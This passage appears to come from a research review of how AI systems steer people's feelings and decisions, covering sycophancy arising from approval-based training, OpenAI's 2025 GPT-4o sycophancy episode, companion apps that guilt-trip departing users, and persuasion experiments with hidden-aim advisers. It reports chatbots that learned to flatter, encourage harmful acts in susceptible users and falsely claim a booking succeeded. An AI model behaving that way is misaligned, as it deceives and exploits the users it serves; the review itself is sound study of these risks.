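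Other researchers have studied advice instead of rewards. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), Musaffar and colleagues studied teams in which people decide how much influence to give each teammate, including an AI assistant. They modelled how that influence changes over time and used the models to train an assistant that damaged the team's decisions. They report that doing so took only limited data. In the 2026 conference version, they note that a model based on principles from cognitive psychology predicted people's behaviour almost as well as one based on machine learning. They list the artificial task as a limitation.

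People also differ in how easily such a program can steer them. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analysed the two-square and key-pressing tasks with much smaller networks, which are easier to inspect. A measure of people's behaviour before any steering began predicted how far the adversary would shift them. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.60, which accounts for about 36 per cent of the variation. Just over a third of people resisted, and those who did had started out nearly indifferent between the options.

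The same measure could help protect people. George and colleagues propose fitting a small network to each user's records and raising an alarm if the user's underlying preferences drift outside the normal range. But on a commercial platform, preferences also drift for innocent reasons, such as a new hobby or a new baby, and the alarm would have to distinguish these changes from steering.

### Emotion and adaptation

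All these methods look for predictable errors, whether or not emotion causes them. An experiment could separate nerves from other causes by having two groups play the same program with the same time limits, but one group for much higher stakes. If the program's traps worked more often in that group, and worked best on the players whose heart rates rose most, the program would be benefiting from nerves. To show that it was aiming at nerves, the researchers would also have to give one version of the program an estimate of each player's stress and find that this version won more often.

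The methods also depend on data from people who behave like the target. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary did somewhat worse against real people than against its imitation of them, and they suggest that one reason may be that the training and testing groups differed. They also point out that an adversary may push people into situations that never came up in the original data, where the imitation's predictions are little better than guesses. The adversary may then be exploiting a weakness that only the imitation has.

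People can adapt too, if they get the chance. Participants in the two-square task made 100 choices without being told that the rewards were designed to steer them, but Kaufman's challengers had days to practise and a good idea of what the program was doing. Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day. He said afterwards that playing many one-minute games against the versions of Leela that give up a queen had helped. Several other grandmasters tried and did not come close, so practice alone may not be enough.

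## How chatbots come to act on users' feelings

The program steered people's choices in the two-square task because researchers had trained it to. A chatbot can learn to influence its users' feelings without anyone setting that goal, because its training and later versions depend partly on what users like.

A user reveals her emotional state to a chatbot, for example by typing at two in the morning that nobody at work would notice if she left. The model infers something about her from those words and then replies. If she approves of the reply, keeps chatting or pays for a subscription, the company may use her response to train the model further or to decide which version to release.

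Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes how they might reinforce one another. Agreeable replies could bring the user back and lead her to share more sensitive details, which would give the system more to exploit. The studies it cites do not establish the complete loop, which still needs to be tested.

### Inferring what a user feels

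A language model bases its reply on the whole conversation, so a user's distress can change the reply even if the model has no separate component for detecting emotion. For example, distress can make the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found this effect using posts from two Reddit forums, one where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, and one for unpopular opinions.

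Information about the user has a similar effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 models messages that invited agreement, and counted agreement only when the claim called for correction or doubt. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. The models were therefore responding partly to a social setting, not only to facts about the user.

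Users' unstated wants are harder to infer. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, used simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. Predictions of this goal from a user's opening message had a balanced accuracy of only 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

People can also feel understood by a model that knows very little about them. In a trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), some participants used a chatbot with no access to their earlier chats. They still rated it 13 points higher for personalisation if the researchers had made it warm and eager for a relationship. None of these results shows how much a model can infer from a tired or tense voice.

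### How approval can favour flattery

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has refused to go to his sister's wedding because of an old quarrel, and asks whether he was wrong. Reply A is sympathetic but warns that he may regret not going. Reply B tells him he did nothing wrong. Out of 100 people who compare the two, 55 prefer B.

Developers commonly turn such comparisons into scores with the rule

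P(B preferred to A) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_B − r_A))),

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. A preference of 55 per cent gives B a lead of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Further training makes high-scoring replies more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. If A and B are the only possible replies, the best balance between score and penalty is

new odds of B = old odds of B × e^((r_B − r_A)/β).

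The odds of B are its probability divided by that of A, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the model originally gave B one time in ten and β is 0.1, the odds grow 7.4-fold and the model gives B 45 per cent of the time. With β at 0.05, it gives B 86 per cent of the time. A slight majority among the raters has made an occasional reply the usual one, although nobody asked for flattery and 45 of the 100 raters preferred the warning.

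Replies that make users feel guilty can spread in the same way if the company rewards continued use. Suppose 10 per cent of users who say goodnight to a chatbot send another message after the reply "Sleep well", and 20 per cent do after "Already? I'll be lonely". A score that counts further messages favours the second reply, even if the users who answered it were only being polite.

Real preferences can be about as lopsided as those in the wedding example. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how agreeable the replies were in three datasets of human judgements.

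| Collection | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of an open website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable reply about 59 per cent of the time in the first two collections and 52 per cent in the third. But they often preferred agreement when the user was right, which is not a problem. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable reply led by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3 in HH-RLHF, and trailed by 2 in Community Alignment. The researchers conclude that human feedback does not consistently teach flattery. The arithmetic above suggests that even a weak preference can matter, but only where it favours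 agreeing with people who are wrong.

Many developers now also use language models as judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model to satisfy judges whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model whose judges were told to downplay those values. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and values chosen at random moved the results in both directions.

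### Learning whom to flatter

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots directly on users' approval, with other language models playing the users. They started with a small model from Meta that already had safety training and repeatedly retrained it on the conversations that had earned a clear thumbs up or thumbs down.

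In one scenario, simulated users treated the chatbot as a therapist and described a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing. When every user rewarded encouragement to give in, the chatbot learned to provide it within a few rounds. The researchers then had only 2 per cent of users reward it, and gave them backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else suitable advice. It did so even when the backgrounds did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

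The harmful behaviour was difficult to train away. In another scenario, a fault prevented the chatbot from booking a trip, and because users disliked hearing about errors, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of travelling. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy scenario, even when they made up three-quarters of the data.

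Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often included proposals to manipulate people for their own benefit. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so although this behavior resembles a chosen tactic, it is safer to call it a learned effect. The researchers decided which users would reward harmful replies, and training led the model to produce replies that those users rewarded. The experiment therefore cannot show how many real users give such feedback.

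Real users also rarely say they want flattery. To study this, Zhang and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the simulated user's emotional reaction as the reward. They varied the share of simulated users who privately wanted validation, from none to half. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum about disputes, half of them written by people the forum's readers had judged to be at fault.

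Before this training, the model told 34 per cent of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault of theirs. It did the same for 61 per cent of the blameless ones. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of validation-seekers in training raised the figure for at-fault posters by 3 to 4 points. A model trained without such users hardly changed.

The model might have become worse at telling who was at fault, or it might have become readier to clear everybody. Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities with two measures from signal-detection theory:

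d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½(z(H) + z(F)).

H is the share of blameless posters the model clears, F is the share of at-fault posters it clears, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means the model separates the two groups better, and a lower c means it clears people more readily. The original shares give a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.07. Raising the proportion of validation-seekers from none to half lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ slightly, by 0.12. If the original shares shifted by these amounts, the model would clear about half of the at-fault posters and 79 per cent of the blameless ones.

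The model had become more lenient with everyone, including people who asked it to tell them directly if they were wrong. Across the models trained with validation-seekers, the share of at-fault posters who were cleared rose by 11 percentage points when they asked for honesty and by 13 when they made no request. When users stated their goals during training, the model instead flattered selectively, as in the earlier experiment. It cleared at least 96 per cent of those who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with people who had other goals.

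These users were also simulated. Zhang and colleagues then tested six models that other teams had trained for empathy and released. When people who were at fault asked for honesty, five of the six cleared them of blame more often than the models they were built from did. But the empathy-trained models also differ from the originals in other ways, so the empathy training may not be the cause.

Standard tests largely missed both kinds of flattery. Williams and colleagues' harmful models often scored no worse than the original model on tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Zhang and colleagues' models scored between 48 and 58 on EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, compared with 50.3 before training. Their scores did not consistently rise or fall with the share of validation-seekers.

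### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. According to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

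OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes made together, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made it worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Letting the model remember earlier chats also increased sycophancy in some cases. This is the company's own early assessment, and it does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

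Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. A small group of users seemed to like the new model in a trial. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. Flattery could therefore have reached the public even if OpenAI had never trained the model on the ratings, since a company that keeps whichever version users prefer is also selecting for approval.

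OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over problems of personality or honesty, even when trials with users look good. It still considers user feedback useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's earlier admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

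### Answering a goodbye

Companies that make companion chatbots, which are sold or used as friends, partners or confidants, have a more direct reason to keep their users. Many of these chatbots earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, all of which benefit from longer use. Two of them, Chai and Replika, have millions of active users, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

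In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. Across three sets of real conversations, between 12 and 23 per cent included a farewell, rising to more than half among some of the longest. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave, while the app still has time to respond.

The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. They classed the app's reply as manipulative in 59 per cent of cases on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.ai and 13.5 per cent on Chai, an average of 37.4 per cent across the five. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

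About a third of the manipulative replies suggested the user was leaving too soon. Others implied the chatbot would suffer, pressed for an answer, hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, described physically holding the user back, or ignored the goodbye.

To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 1,161 adults to chat with a bot of their own for 15 minutes. Each participant then sent a farewell and received one of six replies at random. They could leave at once or stay up to ten more minutes.

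| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Says it exists solely for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

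All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than a neutral farewell did. De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as up to 14 times as many messages, although the averages in the table give nearly 16. The ratio is so large partly because people who received the neutral farewell sent almost no further messages. The most effective reply added about three messages and less than a minute and a half.

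In questionnaires about how they felt after the chatbot's reply, people promised "one more thing" reported more curiosity, and more curious people sent more messages, wrote more words and stayed longer. Angrier people also sent more messages and wrote more words after every kind of manipulative reply, but they did not stay longer, probably because they wrote short rebukes. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people kept chatting. The researchers assigned the replies at random but not the feelings, so the evidence that the replies kept people chatting is stronger than the evidence about why.

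The study found no effect of guilt, even though some of the replies clearly appealed to it. A 15-minute acquaintance may be too short for guilt, which usually depends on a closer relationship. Politeness may have kept some people talking instead. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply and found courteous answers in 43 per cent. In three-quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving.

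A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the promise of "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen. In a third, 1,137 people read an exchange from a fictional company's app. They were much more inclined to stop using the app and criticise it to others when the chatbot said it existed solely for the user, but not when it promised "one more thing". A company that tracked both usage and complaints would therefore have reason to prefer the promise.

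The study does not establish what causes the apps' replies. A company may have instructed its app to delay departures (a designed effect), or training for continued use may have produced the replies (a learned effect). The replies could also come from the characters. On Character.ai, for example, users create the characters, and someone may have written a jealous boyfriend who behaves like those in fiction. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without trying to delay them, but its example does not establish which of these causes produced the replies in other apps.

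Researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology have catalogued 37 chatbot "dark patterns", designs that steer users against their own interests. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* reports that the researchers looked at ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as well as companion apps. The catalogue describes what chatbots might do but does not measure how often they do it.

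### Attachment and loneliness

A few extra messages do little harm, but users who become attached to a chatbot may return for months. It is hard to tell whether the chatbot makes them lonelier, because lonely people are more likely to seek one out. Suppose 40 out of 100 lonely people and 10 out of 100 others start using a companion app that has no effect on loneliness. Among users, 80 per cent are lonely, compared with 40 per cent of non-users.

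Surveys of existing users cannot show whether chatbots make people more isolated. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. Heavier users had smaller social networks, but they might have withdrawn from other people because of the chatbot or turned to it because they had few people to talk to.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a randomised study of ChatGPT, described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The study compared text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice, and also compared personal conversations with other kinds. It measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Goethe-Institut's *Artificial empathy* reports that, among about 1,000 users, heavy use was associated with more loneliness, stronger attachment and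 less contact with others.

That correlation is weaker evidence than the word "randomised" suggests. The researchers randomly assigned voices and kinds of conversation, but how much people chatted also depended on their own habits and needs, so lonelier participants may have chatted more. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) notes that loneliness is both a cause and an effect of problematic internet use, and that heavy use alone cannot explain how chatbots affect people.

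There is also evidence that chatbots can help users. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each session, and on most days they felt less lonely than a control group. Loneliness in the control group also fell over the week, perhaps because the daily questionnaires felt like someone checking in. The study is therefore stronger evidence of short-term relief than of lasting improvement.

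In their trial, Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute randomly assigned 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population, to chatbots of different warmth. Participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. To vary the warmth, the researchers identified a pattern in a model's internal activity that produced relationship-seeking behavior. They added or subtracted this pattern to create five versions, from cold and formal to intensely warm.

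Warmer versions of the chatbot increased attachment. People who used them reported about 6 points more sadness, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended, and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. Moderate warmth had the strongest effect, while the warmest version put some people off. The chatbot's ability to remember earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

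In 23 per cent of participants, this sadness grew over the month while their liking for the chatbot fell. Kirk and colleagues regard this pattern as a sign of dependency, but it is based on questionnaire answers and is not a diagnosis. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When the warm version also discussed emotional topics, there was about one more for every 11 people.

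Chatting with a warm version for a month had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Chats improved people's mood immediately afterwards, but by less as the weeks passed. People assigned to emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than a separate group who had chatted only once, which suggests that they missed a benefit rather than suffered harm. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-chat group. An average over the general population could also hide serious harm to a few vulnerable users.

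In the trial's first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. They never found the warm versions more helpful. A developer who trains a chatbot on ratings from single conversations therefore measures the appeal of warmth when it is near its peak.

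## Whether emotional tactics change what people decide

Companion apps that respond to a goodbye with an emotional appeal keep people chatting for a minute or so longer. Spending money or changing one's mind about a medicine is a bigger step. To show that emotion causes such decisions, researchers would need to compare two versions of a conversation that differ only in whether they include an emotional appeal, and then have people make a decision that requires them to give something up. Each of the main experiments meets only some of these requirements.

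### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, on public policy, investment and health supplements in each of three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India). Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. They then either discussed the subject with the model for at least five exchanges or read a set of cards, and gave their opinion again. In the British and American investment studies, for example, they divided an imaginary 1,000 pounds or dollars between a steady fund and a risky one.

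The researchers also asked participants to act on their opinions. People in the policy studies could sign a petition and donate part of a £3 bonus (or its local equivalent) to a campaign group. Those in the investment studies could stake an extra bonus on the split they had chosen, and those in the health studies could trade their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, but participants learned this only afterwards.

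The cards also argued for one side only. The results therefore measure how much more a conversation swayed people than one-sided reading, and they include the effect of good arguments as well as manipulative ones. In one version the model had a covert goal, and in the other it was also told to use manipulative tactics. The table gives the share of people initially against the promoted side who switched to it.

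| Subject | Cards | Model with a covert goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The effect was largest for investment. The odds of switching (the number who switched divided by the number who did not) were 3.4 times as high with the manipulative model as with the cards.

The conversations had less effect on what people did with their money. About 61 per cent of those who talked to either version staked their investment bonus, compared with 52 per cent of those who read the cards. In the policy studies, 15 per cent donated after a conversation and 12 per cent after the cards, a gap that could be due to chance. In the health studies, the model made no detectable difference to how many people paid for a trial.

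The model may have done poorly in health partly because the cards were strong, presenting their points as reviews by people who had tried the supplements. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on this subject. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have made it stick closely to the information it had been given.

### Whether more manipulation meant more influence

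Akbulut and colleagues use "propensity" to mean how often manipulative cues appear, and "efficacy" to mean how much beliefs and behaviour change compared with the cards. They looked for eight cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, pressure to conform, and "othering" (blaming or belittling an out-group). A second language model checked every reply in the policy studies for these cues.

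At least one manipulative cue was detected in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the covert goal. More than tripling the rate of manipulative replies had little visible effect on what people decided. With the instructions to manipulate, 49 per cent of opponents switched sides, compared with 46 per cent without them, and about 40 per cent of people signed the petition, compared with 39 per cent. The difference in switching could be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a true increase of about nine percentage points.

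In each of the three subjects, the researchers compared the two versions of the model on two belief outcomes and two action outcomes. The manipulative version did significantly better in three of the twelve comparisons, one in investment and two in health. All three concerned beliefs. The researchers did not count cues in those subjects, so it is unclear whether additional emotional pressure made the difference.

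In the policy conversations, people who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position. People were more likely to move towards it if they received messages that used othering or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them.

The model chose its cues during the conversation and may have used fear when someone was already resisting, so the result does not show that fear and guilt backfire. Similarly, if a doctor frightened only the patients who refused their pills, the frightened patients would take fewer pills than the others even if fear did not discourage them. The result also does not show that emotion in general is ineffective, since othering often works by stirring up hostility.

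The counts are uncertain. The judging model was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples, but only 57 per cent on a set chosen to include difficult ones. People also disagreed about the difficult cases, so a better model would not remove all the uncertainty.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary problems to discuss with GPT-4o. Some participants chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. Others imagined having low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work, and chose how to cope with each. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful tracker, for example, might cost less at first but require a subscription that eventually exceeded the buyer's budget.

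Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with an adviser. One group had a neutral adviser. Another had an adviser with a hidden aim. Its instructions awarded it 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third group's adviser had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as charm, guilt trips and urgency.

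| Switched to a harmful option | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The article's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8 per cent with the neutral adviser and 62.3 per cent with the hidden aim. Both sets of figures show a large effect from the hidden aim and no measurable further effect from the list of tactics.

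Emotional pressure may still have had an effect. Even without the list, the adviser had instructions to consider the user's emotions and the weaknesses that went with their personality, so it could easily have used emotional appeals anyway. Testing the effect of emotional pressure would require another adviser that pursued the same hidden aim using only claims about the products.

The sample was also too small to detect a moderate benefit from the tactics. Each of the six groups made about 116 decisions, so even if every decision were independent, the difference between two groups would be uncertain by about 13 percentage points in either direction.

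The tactics may also have made people suspicious of the adviser. In the purchase scenarios, 29 per cent of people whose adviser had the list remarked afterwards that it seemed to have an ulterior motive, compared with 13 per cent of those whose adviser had only the hidden aim. This suspicion could have offset some of the tactics' extra influence. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than one in ten people noticed anything.

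When the adviser did use tactics from the list, they were mostly ones meant to make people feel good. It used pleasure induction in 46 per cent of its replies about emotional problems, and guilt trips in 5 per cent. Urgency appeared in 3 per cent of replies about purchases and hardly ever elsewhere. The experiment therefore provides more evidence about pleasant tactics than about fear or guilt.

Because all the choices were hypothetical, participants lost nothing by taking the adviser's word, which may have made them easier to sway than shoppers spending their own money. In the emotional scenarios, they may instead have been harder to sway, because someone in a real quarrel may be more upset and more eager for guidance than someone imagining one.

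### Urgency compared with authority

*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) compared an emotional tactic with three others. Each of the 120 participants completed twelve tasks in which an AI made a suggestion. Some suggestions used emotional urgency (fear, scarcity or time pressure). Others used claims of expert authority, claims that most people agreed (social proof) or appeals to the good of others (altruism). Neutral suggestions were comparable but used none of these tactics.

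The researchers scored the responses on a "behavioural vulnerability index" from 0 to 1. Messages invoking authority scored highest at 0.58, followed by emotional urgency at 0.53, social proof at 0.49 and altruism at 0.46, while neutral messages scored 0.22. The strength of a message mattered more than its type. Urgency scored 0.37 in its mildest form and 0.69 in its strongest.

These scores are not the percentages of people who followed the AI's suggestions. The index combines three measures:

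α₁C + α₂(1 − T) + α₃E.

C is compliance, T is a measure of trust, E is emotional reactivity, and the α terms are weights, whose values the article does not state. If the weights are equal and an urgent message raises E from 0.2 to 0.8 without changing anyone's decision or trust, the index rises by 0.2, about two-thirds of the gap between urgent and neutral messages. An emotional tactic can therefore get a high score just by upsetting people.

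The trust term is also hard to interpret. Asif and colleagues describe it as the change in people's trust in AI, yet their formula appears to count someone who ends up trusting AI less as more vulnerable. They recorded whether each person accepted or rejected each suggestion. Those rates would measure more directly whether emotional tactics change decisions, but the article reports only the combined index.

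Some of the statistics are inconsistent too. The article reports that the type of message explained 41 per cent of the relevant variation in the index (a partial η² of 0.41), but the figure calculated from its test statistic, F(4,476) = 28.41, is 19 per cent. It also gives the correlation between a message's strength and the index as both 0.71 and 0.90. The experiment is weak evidence for ranking authority above urgency, although that ranking is plausible.

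### The case for information

Research on political persuasion suggests that facts, or at least factual claims, influence people more than emotional tactics do. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (*Science*, 2025), reports a large set of experiments. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, how much factual content a chatbot's replies contained mattered more than the model's size or whether it tailored its arguments to the individual.

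Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysing 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

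Championship debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for hours, moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control conversation did. The AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It also beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. When 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of practice with the same AI, it still beat them by 4.1 points.

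The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' replies. Normally its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under these limits, the AI made 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far they moved opinions. This does not prove that the claims caused the shifts, because the researchers did not randomly vary the number of claims while holding everything else constant. Shorter and slower replies also lowered people's ratings of how well they felt understood by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and their ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12.

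The human persuaders said that in 71 per cent of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. This is limited evidence, because the persuaders chose their own approach and described it themselves, and telling a story well may be harder than quoting a statistic.

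These experiments cannot show how persuasive an emotionally manipulative AI would be, because in every opinion experiment the researchers told the AI to rely on information and never told it to frighten people or make them feel guilty. The participants were also discussing public policy with persuaders they didn't know. A chatbot that someone has confided in for a year might have more success with guilt.

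The influence may still have been harmful, even though information was important to it. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making inaccurate claims, and inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. An AI that produces dozens of claims faster than anyone can check them may weaken a person's reasoning without arousing any emotion. If it makes false claims to mislead people, it is manipulating them even if they stay calm.

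### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI had instructions to explain what an individual donation achieves, which is information, but facts about children in need can also arouse pity. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers for stirring their emotions and for making them think about how they would regret not giving. However, they also rated it higher on all 14 questions about its methods, so they may have been reporting only that it had convinced them. The experiment does not separate the effect of the facts from that of the feelings they produced.

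Information may also work better on opinions than on actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, used real petitions and compared eight strategies for getting people to act. One used vivid imagery to arouse empathy and moral outrage, and another asked people to imagine regretting their inaction. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this work as showing that conversations dense with information are less effective at getting people to take political action, and that an AI's effects on attitudes can be unrelated to its effects on behaviour. How well an AI changes opinions on policy is therefore a poor guide to whether an emotional appeal will get someone to sign or pay.

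Most of the influence also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A brief effect can still matter if the person signs a contract during the conversation, and a chatbot that talks to someone every day could renew its influence before it fades.

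### Who is most affected

There is only limited evidence that lonely, distressed or very trusting people are easier to manipulate, partly because studies often measure something else.

In the purchase scenarios, Sabour and colleagues found that people with lower self-esteem made more harmful switches (p = 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about 3 per cent of the time). Unemployed people and those with more trust in AI also seemed to do worse, but those links did not meet the usual 5 per cent threshold. The researchers tested many traits, so one or two would be likely to meet that threshold by chance.

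The researchers also used their statistical model to look for traits linked to worse choices across all the advisers, including the neutral one. People with low self-esteem might have made worse choices whoever advised them. To show that these people were easier to manipulate, the researchers would have had to test whether the hidden aim affected them more than it affected confident people.

Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India were more likely to make commitments in the health and policy studies, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. But these comparisons between countries combine people who talked to the model with people who read the cards, so the differences may reflect a general willingness to sign, donate or buy rather than a particular weakness for AI persuasion.

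Hackenburg and colleagues divided their participants into subgroups by 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was statistically clear in 45 of the 49 subgroups. It was somewhat larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). It was also larger among people who initially disagreed, perhaps because their views could shift further. But the AI's advantage could still be small in a highly persuadable group if humans persuaded that group about as easily.

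The effect of age is also uncertain. Asif and colleagues recruited participants through academic mailing lists and professional online communities. The participants' average age was 28.6, and all of them had used conversational AI before, so the results are weak evidence of how a widowed pensioner using a chatbot for the first time would respond.

None of these experiments set out to recruit lonely or distressed people. Sabour and colleagues came closest to measuring loneliness by asking about social support, but they do not list social support among the traits linked to harmful choices. They also excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness, so the experiment cannot show how depression or severe anxiety would have affected the results.

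### What ethics rules keep out of the laboratory

Sabour and colleagues excluded these people to protect them. A research ethics committee will not approve an experiment in which a chatbot tells a suicidal person that nobody else cares about them, or persuades a gambler to borrow money. Akbulut and colleagues state that causing real harm would be indefensible, and limited the possible loss to a small bonus. In both experiments, participants learned about the deception immediately afterwards.

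These limits can hide effects concentrated in a few people. Suppose that 5 per cent of the population is highly vulnerable, and that a guilt appeal changes the decision of 40 per cent of them but only 2 per cent of everyone else. The appeal would change 3.9 per cent of decisions overall, and about half of the people affected would be vulnerable. A study that excluded vulnerable people would find an effect of only 2 per cent.

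Online samples can leave out vulnerable people even when no rule excludes them. Participants in a paid study must sign up, concentrate and finish the tasks, which a person in crisis may be unable to do. Of the 326 people who registered for the Sabour experiment, 72 left after the opening questionnaire.

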